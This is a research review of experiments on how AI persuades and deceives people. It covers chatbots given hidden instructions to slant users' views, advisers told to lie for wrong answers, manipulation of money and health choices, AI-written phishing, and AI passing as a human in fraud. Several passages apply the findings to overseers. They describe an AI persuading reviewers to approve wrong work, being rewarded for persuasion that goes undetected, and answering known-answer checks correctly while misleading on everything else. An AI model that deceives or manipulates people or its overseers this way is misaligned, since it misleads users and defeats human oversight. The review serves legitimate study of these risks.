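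A video had about the same effect as the chatbot in that experiment, and showing one on YouTube costs about 5 cents. Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would be only 1% as effective on YouTube as in a survey, which gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and they made no similar reduction for the chatbot. With the median expert's estimate of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. The framework is more useful than this particular comparison. Newer models have since been more persuasive than campaign advertisements in survey experiments, which lowers the cost per vote but doesn't make people more likely to start a conversation with a chatbot.

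### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

A company that already runs a popular chatbot could try to persuade its users without paying for conversations, by changing the chatbot's instructions and waiting for users to bring up the relevant subject. To test this, Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file upload, and emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks for paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

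The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The control group (1,106 people) kept the ordinary assistant. The covert group (1,422) got one with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. The overt group (632) kept the ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

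The researchers chose basic income because opinions about it should have been easy to influence. Politicians seldom discuss it, so few Americans have firm opinions, and it has had supporters in both parties. It also fits naturally into everyday talk about jobs, money and automation. AI companies might have a motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment that their products cause.

The hidden instruction was for the assistant to add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation and "only when it fits organically". The researchers refined the wording with software that repeatedly rewrote the instruction and scored each version on how often the assistant raised basic income, how naturally it did so, and whether it argued for and against equally often. The software did not select for wording that changed people's minds.

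### Eight weeks against one conversation

The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95% confidence intervals for the effects on opinion. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month is a proxy for a vote on the policy.

| | Covert, over eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |
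| Median words naming basic income, per conversation that raised it | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in sense that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The covert effect on attitudes is barely distinguishable from zero, and the effect on the policy item can't be distinguished from zero. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment also detected no effect.

The comparison partly favours the overt conversation, because participants gave their opinions as soon as it ended, while some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. The researchers cancelled a planned second survey, so nobody knows how long the overt effect lasted. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about two-fifths of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same share remained here, the overt effect would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD,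 still four times the covert effect.

### Why so few people received the message

Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. The assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% of the group without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

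The assistant would have had even fewer opportunities with other political subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, while immigration came up in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

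It was also harder for the assistant to argue against basic income than for it, since criticising a policy usually means introducing it first. This may explain why the covert assistant moved opponents more than supporters (0.057 SD versus 0.022), while the overt conversation moved supporters more (0.42 versus 0.22). Supporters probably moved less in the covert condition because they saw fewer arguments, not because they were harder to persuade.

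### Why the message did little when it arrived

If the covert effect was smaller only because arguments were rare, people who met one should have moved about as far as those in the overt group. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share, as researchers do in canvassing experiments when some people don't answer the door, gives an effect of 0.068 SD on people who met an argument, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Rarity therefore accounts for about half of the tenfold gap in effect, leaving a fivefold gap among people who received the message.

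Part of the remaining gap is probably due to the effect fading over time. The corrected estimate was 0.14 SD among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and these people may differ from the rest, but it suggests that recent arguments had more effect than older ones.

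Brevity is another likely reason. A 54-word aside in a conversation about something else gives a person little to think about and no reason to reply.

Velez and colleagues also report that meeting more arguments did not produce a larger effect. They replayed each person's earlier conversations under the hidden instruction to predict how many openings that person would provide. The third with the most predicted openings met an average of 1.87 arguments each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but moved no further. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of arguments, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further, and the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. The result also doesn't show what effect 20 or 50 arguments would have.

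In a pilot on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to stress the benefits for mental health and not to volunteer any harms. The other half got a balanced account. The slanted version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later, though by nine weeks the effect was too small to detect. The pilot suggests that covert persuasion can have much effect on subjects that users raise themselves, where a hidden slant can shape the whole conversation, although Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade openly.

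### What users noticed

Even the restrained covert assistant made people slightly suspicious. They rated it as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was about 0.12 SD, or roughly an eighth of a point on a five-point scale, and barely statistically significant. Their trust in the assistant did not measurably fall, and they sent about as many messages as everyone else. But they were paid to use it, so it is hard to tell whether they would otherwise have stopped.

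Hiding the argument seems to have helped little. The covert assistant was about a tenth as persuasive as the overt one and about a twelfth as noticeable, so it persuaded people roughly as much relative to the suspicion it raised. Suspicion can also carry over to other uses of AI. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), participants who got the stronger warning that a chatbot was biased became 0.20 SD less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again.

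### Limits in both directions

Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Payment kept people talking, the extra prompts steered them towards economics, and few people had already made up their minds on the issue. Both steps would be harder on abortion or in a presidential election.

Other features of the experiment limited how persuasive the assistant could be. It could mention basic income only briefly, had not been trained to persuade, and did not draw on slanted sources. Participants had used it for only a month beforehand, and the consent form warned them that they might encounter persuasive information. A company could also slant answers on many subjects instead of promoting a single policy. That would reach far more people, but it would also give outside auditors more answers in which to detect the slant.

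The result is therefore a good estimate of the effect of one cautious strategy. A less cautious company could probably persuade more people, at a greater risk of discovery. If the true effect is as large as 1 percentage point, it could also decide a close election.

### Repeated conversations

Eight weeks is long for a persuasion experiment, but most participants met the argument only once or twice, if at all. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same subject, either climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

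Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that people who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Ratings of opinion change varied more, and trust in AI was their strongest predictor. People may say a conversation influenced them while keeping their original view.

The title claims more than this design can support. The study had no control group and did not randomly assign people's trust in AI. The models were told to point out fallacies in the participant's reasoning, keep replies to about 100 words and stop the participant from changing the subject. They had no side to argue, so a person who was already worried about climate change might have had no reason to become less worried. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations, and those who found the model irritating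 may have been more likely to quit.

Two other studies suggest that the effect of repetition depends on whether the AI deserves trust. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people discussed the accuracy of news with an AI over a month. Their rate of agreement with it rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while a measure of their independent thinking did not change. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants followed a deceptive model's advice less with each successive question but kept following a truthful model's advice. An adviser who is nearly always right could therefore gain influence over time, as in Rushing's story of the politician and the aide. None of these experiments tested an AI that earns trust for months and then misleads someone once.

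### Voters and overseers

Because of the gap between survey and field results, a forecast of mass influence will be far too high if it multiplies the effect from a survey experiment by the number of people who use chatbots. In everyday use, voters can ignore political messages, most of them rarely bring up politics with a chatbot, and a company that pushes too hard may lose customers.

Few of these obstacles protect an overseer, who has to read what the AI writes. The AI doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, because the subject is its own work, and it can argue at whatever length the overseer will read. The overt conversation and the social media pilot resemble this situation more than the covert arm does, though both measured average shifts in opinion rather than approval of a wrong answer.

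A voter who notices that a chatbot is pushing a view can stop using it, while an overseer can mark the answer down. Marking it down helps, but if developers train the model on those marks, they penalise the attempts at persuasion that overseers detect and reward the ones overseers miss.

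## Experiments in which AI argues for wrong answers or bad choices

Some experiments use questions with a correct answer, or choices with one clearly better option, and have an AI argue for a wrong answer or a worse option. These experiments can show how often AI leads people into error. Experiments on political opinions can't, because someone who changes their mind about basic income has not necessarily made a mistake. Participants are also closer to the position of an overseer, who has to decide whether an answer is right while the AI makes a case for it.

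### Advisers with a good or bad record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. The questions were tricky enough that participants got only about half right, no better than guessing. Each participant answered all 30, then discussed five with an adviser and answered those again. In the first three experiments, the participants were American undergraduates and the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew that the adviser might be wrong, but not that it had been told which answer to defend.

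Over the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback. The table shows the share who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's original answer | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Adviser always wrong before |
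|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| A correct one they were about 95% sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| A correct one they were about 95% sure of | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still talked nearly half of the participants out of a correct answer they had felt almost certain about.

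Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched by chance on questions they were unsure about, but only about 3% on questions they were confident about. They also had some participants read a one-line message stating the AI's answer, with no conversation. Without feedback, that message changed only 16% to 19% of the correct answers participants were confident in, so the conversation was much more persuasive than the message alone.

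### A rock in a canoe

One of the questions is about a person sitting in a canoe in a swimming pool, with a rock on board. If the person puts the rock into the pool, does the water level go up or down? When the researchers tested the questions beforehand, only 19% of people got this one right.

The level goes down. A floating canoe displaces as much water as it and its load weigh, whereas a sunken rock displaces only its own volume. For example, a 3 kg rock with a volume of one litre displaces three litres of water in the canoe and one litre at the bottom of the pool, so the level falls as if someone had removed two litres.

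An adviser assigned to argue for "up" could truthfully point out that the sunken rock takes up space in the water. This sounds decisive to anyone who forgets that the canoe now floats higher, and noticing that omission takes almost as much understanding as answering the question unaided.

Other wrong answers are much harder to defend. If a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, it half-fills the jar on day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. Anyone can check the answer by counting back one day, and the model's arguments for day 5 tended to turn into the correct reasoning. Better models may not have this difficulty. In the researchers' last experiment, GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, though they had by then removed the sourdough question and some others on which models struggled to defend a wrong answer.

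### What feedback changes

When people were confident in their answers, feedback cut an always-wrong adviser's success rate in persuading them from 48% to 21%, which is not clearly above chance. When they were unsure, the rate was still 61%, even though they had just seen the adviser fail four times and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

The same feedback seems to have made people more vulnerable to an adviser that had always been right. The adviser talked 67% of participants out of a confident correct answer when feedback had confirmed its four earlier correct answers, compared with 38% of those who got no feedback. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is large. This result is a small-scale version of Rushing's trusted-adviser argument.

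Jones and colleagues put more emphasis on trust that starts high and falls after errors. In their last experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of its disagreements in the first conversation, before it had any track record, while human advisers won 50%. This leaves little room for a good record to increase trust, though it can add more on questions where people resist at first.

People had some ability to spot false arguments without feedback. In the first four conversations of the experiment on confident answers, the adviser won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet people who had rejected some of its false claims were no more resistant in the fifth conversation. They seem to have decided it was wrong about a particular question without concluding that it was a bad adviser.

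Even participants who got feedback could not tell why the adviser was failing. Those with the always-wrong adviser thought it was about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. An overseer who mistakes deliberate deception for error might respond by asking the AI to be more careful.

### When truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues found that true answers were easier to argue for than false ones only under certain conditions. A large advantage for truth would let an overseer learn a lot just by listening to the arguments. They pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison, and estimated that arguing for the true answer raised an AI adviser's success rate by about 1 percentage point when a participant was 50% confident and by 17 points at 90% confidence. Nearly all of the difference came from people who were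 already right and became harder to persuade as their confidence rose. Even at 90% confidence, they estimate that the AI would talk 60% of the people who were initially right out of the correct answer.

In the last experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap that is not quite statistically significant. Much of the human gap came from advisers who had to argue for something they thought was false, who succeeded only 26% of the time. Truth may therefore have an advantage in ordinary conversation partly because people find it hard to lie well, which offers less protection against a model that lies fluently.

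### Expertise and other traits

Participants rated their own training in physics, logic and probability. Those with more training answered slightly more accurately and confidently, but were no better at resisting the adviser. This is worrying but weak evidence that expert overseers could be misled as easily as other people. Only 3% of ratings were "advanced", meaning a university major or professional training, and the researchers chose questions that go against most people's intuitions. A physicist who knows why the canoe rises has a specific reason to reject the adviser's argument, and a general rating of expertise may not capture that knowledge.

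People who enjoyed effortful thinking more did resist the adviser better. Each standard deviation increase in this trait was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points lower for the adviser, which is small compared with the effect of feedback. Among the adviser's tactics, flattery had the strongest association with success, even when it came in the opening message. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so something else about those conversations may explain the link.

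### Quiz takers with money at stake

Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, which may have made them quicker to defer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports an experiment with 1,242 people in which quiz takers did earn money for correct answers. They answered ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, argued for an assigned answer, which was right for some questions in each quiz and wrong for others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer.

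| | Steering toward the right answer | Steering toward the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Accuracy with a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers. They chose the wrong answer 46% of the time, but people working alone were wrong 30% of the time, so Claude caused only some of those errors. Its persuasion rate, the share of otherwise correct answers that it turned into wrong ones, was about 22%, compared with about 11% for human persuaders. A later experiment with DeepSeek v3 found a similar drop of 17.5 points on a partly different set of questions.

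Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. It also used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally". An analysis of the chats linked these words to Claude's success, but the cause may be some other feature of its writing that tends to occur with them.

The quiz takers gradually became more resistant to deceptive advice. Claude's success rate in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points over the whole quiz. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident of a correct answer despite Claude's objections, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Part of this drop could be due to stubborn people, who would both resist once and comply less afterwards, but nothing similar happened with human persuaders.

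This qualifies the bleak result from Jones and colleagues, since it suggests people can sometimes learn to distrust an AI when it contradicts something they know. The quizzes had twice as many questions, and the money gave people a reason to look for signs that the AI was unreliable. Still, people learned slowly, and their learning depended on already knowing some of the answers.

### Money, health and personal problems

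Everyday choices seldom have an answer as clear as the one about the canoe. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants from the UK, the US and India. The participants considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two health supplements. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another talked with a model that had the same goal but instructions not to deceive. The control group read one-sided information cards.

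The table shows how many of the people who initially leaned the other way switched to the side the AI or the cards argued for.

| Subject | AI told to manipulate | AI given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health supplements | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Some of these changes may have been small moves across the midpoint of the scale. Effects on behaviour were smaller. About 61% of those who talked with either version of the AI about investments put some of a cash bonus into their chosen portfolio, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The AI also raised the share willing to sign a petition from 34% to about 40%. It had no clear effect on donations or on people's willingness to give up part of their bonus for a supplement.

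Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US on most measures. None of the options was plainly wrong, so the study measures whether AI can steer people's choices more than whether it can lead them into mistakes.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. In the policy conversations, the model told to manipulate used at least one of eight listed tactics in 30.3% of its replies, while the model given only the goal did so in 8.8%. Their effects on people's views were statistically indistinguishable. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on other sources were correlated with more. These correlations are rough because another AI model identified the tactics, and it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. But they suggest that an overseer can't judge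 how dangerous a reply is by how manipulative it sounds.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 233 people in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Participants considered imaginary purchases or personal problems, each with one good option and three designed to be harmful. The harmful purchases included products that did not exist or did far more than the buyer needed, and the harmful responses to personal problems included self-blame. One AI tried to help, another had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

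With the helpful AI, people moved to a harmful option in 28.3% of financial cases and 12.8% of emotional ones, compared with 61.4% and 42.3% with the AI that had only a hidden goal. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful AI in financial cases, which would narrow the gap.) Adding the psychological tactics to the hidden goal made no difference to these rates. In the financial cases, 29% of the people who talked with the AI that used the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the AI that had only the goal. Most people in both groups still called it helpful. The choices had no real consequences for the participants, so they may have followed the advice more readily than they would in their own affairs.

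### Overseers with time, tools and colleagues

A trained overseer would have more time and better tools than these participants. Conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and participants in both the reasoning and the quiz experiments were not allowed to look anything up. A few minutes with a search engine would settle most of the 30 questions. Time and tools should help a great deal when an answer can be checked independently. They help less with the work for which developers most need trustworthy AI, where checking an answer may be as hard as producing it.

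The quiz results show that modest payments are not enough to protect people from bad advice, though higher stakes should make them more careful. A second adviser arguing against the first might protect them more. Jones and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues in which truth had a stronger advantage when AI systems debated each other. With a single adviser, that advantage shrank as the adviser became more persuasive. None of the advisers in the experiments on reasoning questions, quizzes or personal choices faced an opponent.

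Developers can also supply the feedback that protected people by mixing tasks with known answers into an overseer's work and revealing the answers afterwards. This would expose an AI that is often wrong, but not one that answers those tasks correctly and misleads the overseer only on the rest. Such an AI would build up the same kind of track record that made the adviser more persuasive when it argued for a falsehood.

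The advisers had handicaps too. GPT-4.5 had to keep its messages to about 300 characters, and none of the models could practise on a participant and start again. The results are therefore not an upper limit on what AI could do to an undergraduate, let alone an estimate of what it could do to an expert. (Ethical limits also prevent researchers from testing serious harm.)

### Uncertain answers and firm convictions

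It was reasonable for people to defer to the AI on uncertain questions, even though its 89% success rate there looks alarming. Someone who does no better than chance on physics puzzles has good reason to take advice from a system that usually knows the answer. But this system was trying to mislead them, and they had no good way to find out.

Talking someone out of an answer they are 95% sure of is more impressive, but it still falls far short of overcoming a firm conviction. Participants were often sure without good reason, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They also had no personal stake in questions such as how a canoe floats, and they lost nothing by changing an answer. The result gives little reason to think the same adviser could make people betray a friend or hand over their savings.

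An overseer's decisions are often more like those in the puzzles, because approving code or a proof seldom violates a deep commitment. An AI could get many wrong answers approved even if it couldn't make the overseer do anything they firmly opposed.

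## Phishing tests and fraud records: how often people are deceived by a message

Fraudsters who send phishing messages pose as someone the reader trusts in order to get a click, a password or a payment. They seldom need to persuade the reader with an argument, because a reader who thinks a message comes from their bank or employer may simply follow its instructions.

Many organisations run phishing simulations, in which they send staff harmless deceptive messages, usually without saying when, and record who clicks, who enters a password and who reports the message. These tests are good evidence about ordinary behaviour, because the staff are busy with their jobs and have no reason to please a researcher. The organisation normally lets the test messages past its spam filter, so the tests measure how staff respond rather than how well its full defences work.

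### Click rates

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) analysed tests in which 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight messages over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.7% of the messages, and for 4.1% they went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password. They reported about 9% of all the messages as suspicious.

Rates vary so much from one message to another that a single "typical" rate is of little use unless the messages are similar. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received up to eight monthly messages in 2023. The least successful of the ten messages fooled 1.8% of its recipients and the most successful 30.8%. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* covers more than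 2.9 million simulated emails at six institutions, with a median click rate of 16.7%.

A click is also a weak sign of deception, since some people click out of curiosity. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing campaigns at a large American university. Staff clicked on 12.5% of messages, but in the campaigns that asked for a password, only 3.0% of recipients entered one.

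### Training and warnings

Organisations commonly send people who click a link in a phishing test straight to a page of advice, which seems to help very little. Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of training page with a control group that saw only an error message. Training lowered the failure rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which probably explains much of why the effect was so small. People who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

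Lain and colleagues found that training made staff slightly more likely to click on phishing messages. The trained half clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1% of their messages, and the untrained half clicked 3,087 times, on about 5.2%. The researchers suggest that the training page may have given people a false sense that the company was protecting them.

Warnings worked much better. Lain and colleagues showed a randomly chosen group of employees a notice above each simulated phishing message saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw no notice clicked on about 10% of the messages, while those who saw one clicked on less than 4%. A longer notice that listed reasons for suspicion worked no better than a short one. This suggests that a separate system that flags doubtful work may help an overseer more than a general lesson in scepticism, if the system can recognise doubtful work.

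### Messages written by AI

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on 112 volunteers, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*. Between 69% and 79% of recipients clicked on messages based on expert guidelines, while between 30% and 44% clicked on messages written by GPT-4.

A year later, the gap between AI and human experts had closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing message, 54% for a message written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI messages, and 56% for AI messages that a person had checked.

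These percentages are much higher than those in workplace tests, partly because participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and so had reason to expect a message that fitted their interests. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the AI wrote a different message for each person while the experts wrote one for their whole group.

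Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a far larger trial on 7,741 university employees (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026). The university had told the employees to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered all the rates.

| Type of message | Emails sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
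| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

(The 10.0% is a share of emails sent and the other rates are shares of emails delivered. On the same basis as the others, it would be 10.4%.)

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because only people with some public information online could receive a personalised message, while most of those who got a generic one had none. Among the smaller groups who had public information but got a generic message, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked. Comparison with these groups suggests that personalisation raised the click rate by well under a factor of three.

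More information did not help the AI either. Over 12% of people with a small or medium amount of public information about them clicked, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. This matches the experiments on political messages, in which longer profiles of the reader added little.

The human writer, a senior phishing researcher, did more than twice as well as the AI. With only 99 messages delivered, the writer's true rate could be as low as 17%, which is still clearly higher than the AI's. The AI's advantage was that each message cost about three cents instead of taking seven minutes of an expert's time. The trial used freely available models that the researchers could run on their own hardware. None of these phishing trials used a model as capable as those that out-persuaded expert debaters in 2026, so the trials are poor evidence of what the best current systems could do.

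A test on older adults found a fairly low click rate, although they might be expected to do worse. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports sending 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of 4.5% per email sent. The study had no human-written messages for comparison. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email and got up to three messages within a few days, so they may have been unusually alert.

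### From a low rate per message to a high cumulative rate

An attacker can send more than one message. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of falling for each message, and that the results are independent, meaning that the outcome of one message does not change the odds for the next. The chance of resisting all of fifty messages is 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 36%. The chance of falling for at least one is therefore

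1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The same calculation applies to one message sent to each of fifty people, but it is less reliable for fifty messages sent to the same person, because some people are easier to deceive than others. Suppose one person in five falls for 10% of messages and everybody else falls for none. The average rate is still 2%, but after fifty messages each, nearly all of the susceptible fifth have fallen for at least one, so about 20% of people have been deceived instead of 64%.

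We can use the large trials to check which picture is more accurate. The table compares the share of staff who failed at least once with the share expected from the average rates if failures were independent.

| Trial | Average rate per message | Predicted to fail at least once | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, clicks | 5.7% | 37% | 32% |
| Lain and colleagues, dangerous actions | 4.1% | 29% | 25% |
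| Ho and colleagues, clicks | 12.7% | about 65% | 56% |

The measured rates are slightly lower than they would be if failures were independent. In Lain's trial, this is partly because the warnings made two-thirds of the staff much safer than the rest. Repeat failures were also unevenly spread. Nearly 10% of Lain's participants clicked on two or more messages, compared with about 7% expected if failures were independent.

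Hydari and colleagues tested the assumption more directly and found that people who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. They estimate that the click itself, together with the training page it triggered, added between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and that most of the rest of the gap reflects lasting differences in how prone people are to clicking. The increase was larger when the next message resembled the last.

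Some of those differences are related to age. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age*, sent 182 adults sixty simulated emails each over 30 days and found that older participants were more susceptible. But skill at spotting phishing in a laboratory test was only weakly correlated with behaviour at home (0.21), so it would be hard to identify in advance who is safe.

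Phishing can deceive more than a gullible minority. In Ho's trial, the share who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, and hundreds of people who had avoided seven messages fell for the last one. That share was still rising when the trial ended. Eight messages can't show how many people would resist fifty. The estimate depends on whether everyone is equally likely to fall for each message or some people are more susceptible, and these two assumptions give increasingly different results as the most susceptible people fail.

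None of these organisations adapted its messages to what had failed on a particular person. An attacker who did might become more likely to succeed with each attempt, or less likely if the target grew suspicious.

### Fraud that takes weeks

In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks or months, then steers them towards a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations. Most were low-level workers, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to do the work. In one operation of around 300 people, about 87% of the staff only made contact and built trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

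All 34 insiders the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages. None described a fraud that AI ran from beginning to end, and the insiders said forced labour was still cheaper.

To test whether AI could build trust on its own, Gressel and colleagues had volunteers text with two partners for a week. The volunteers thought both were human, but one was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

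Only 22 people completed the experiment, so the difference comes from about six of them. The human partners had six hours of training and did this as part of their normal jobs, whereas professional fraudsters have months of practice. The partners recommended different apps, which may also have affected the result. Installing a free app because someone met through a university study suggested it is a much smaller step than sending that person one's savings. The experiment is better evidence that an AI can pass as a likeable human for a week than that it can defraud people.

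### Losses without a denominator

The FBI's complaint centre recorded about 92,000 fraud victims aged 60 or over in 2021, with losses of $1.7 billion. By 2024, as Heiding and Lermen note, it recorded over 147,000, with losses of nearly $4.9 billion. That is an average of about $33,000 each, though some people lose far more.

These figures count only people who complained. Many victims don't, because they are ashamed, have forgotten or never realised they had been cheated. Surveys find far more fraud. One estimate is that 1 in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment fall victim each year. The FBI's count works out to about 1 in 540 of the roughly 80 million Americans over 60. The difference is about thirtyfold, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same frauds. Surveys also miss cases, because they depend on people recognising and admitting what happened.

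Even a perfect count of victims would not show how persuasive the fraudsters were. For that, one would also need the denominator, the number of people they approached. If fraudsters had to contact 1.5 million people to find 147,000 victims, they succeeded about one time in ten. If they contacted 150 million, it was one in a thousand. (Accounts of cult recruitment have the same gap.)

The denominator is especially hard to define for romance-baiting because the fraudsters choose whom to pursue. Gressel's insiders described dropping people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. A high success rate among those who remained would be weak evidence of the success rate with a person chosen in advance.

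Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, avoided these problems by running a fake scam themselves. They targeted 644 people in the Chicago area, with an average age of 86, who were taking part in a long-term study of ageing. An invented government agency sent them letters, and in some cases emails, warning of suspicious activity on their benefits file. A live caller then tried to phone each person.

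Most of the targets (441) never answered or called back. Of the 203 who spoke to the caller, 97 were sceptical and 106 were not. About 12% of all targets gave away personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Among those who spoke to the caller, close to 40% gave away personal information.

Yu and colleagues think the true risk is higher, because real fraudsters impersonate agencies that exist. Of the people who had responded without scepticism, 6.7% had previously reported being a victim of fraud, compared with 12.6% of the sceptical group. That difference could be due to chance, but the test provides no evidence that people's own reports in surveys identify those most at risk.

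### The police-impersonation telephone hoaxes

A series of telephone hoaxes in the United States shows how much a caller can sometimes get people to do. For about a decade until 2004, a man posing as a police officer phoned fast-food restaurants and told managers that an employee was suspected of theft. He then talked the managers into detaining and strip-searching the employee. Around 70 such cases came to light, in some 30 states.

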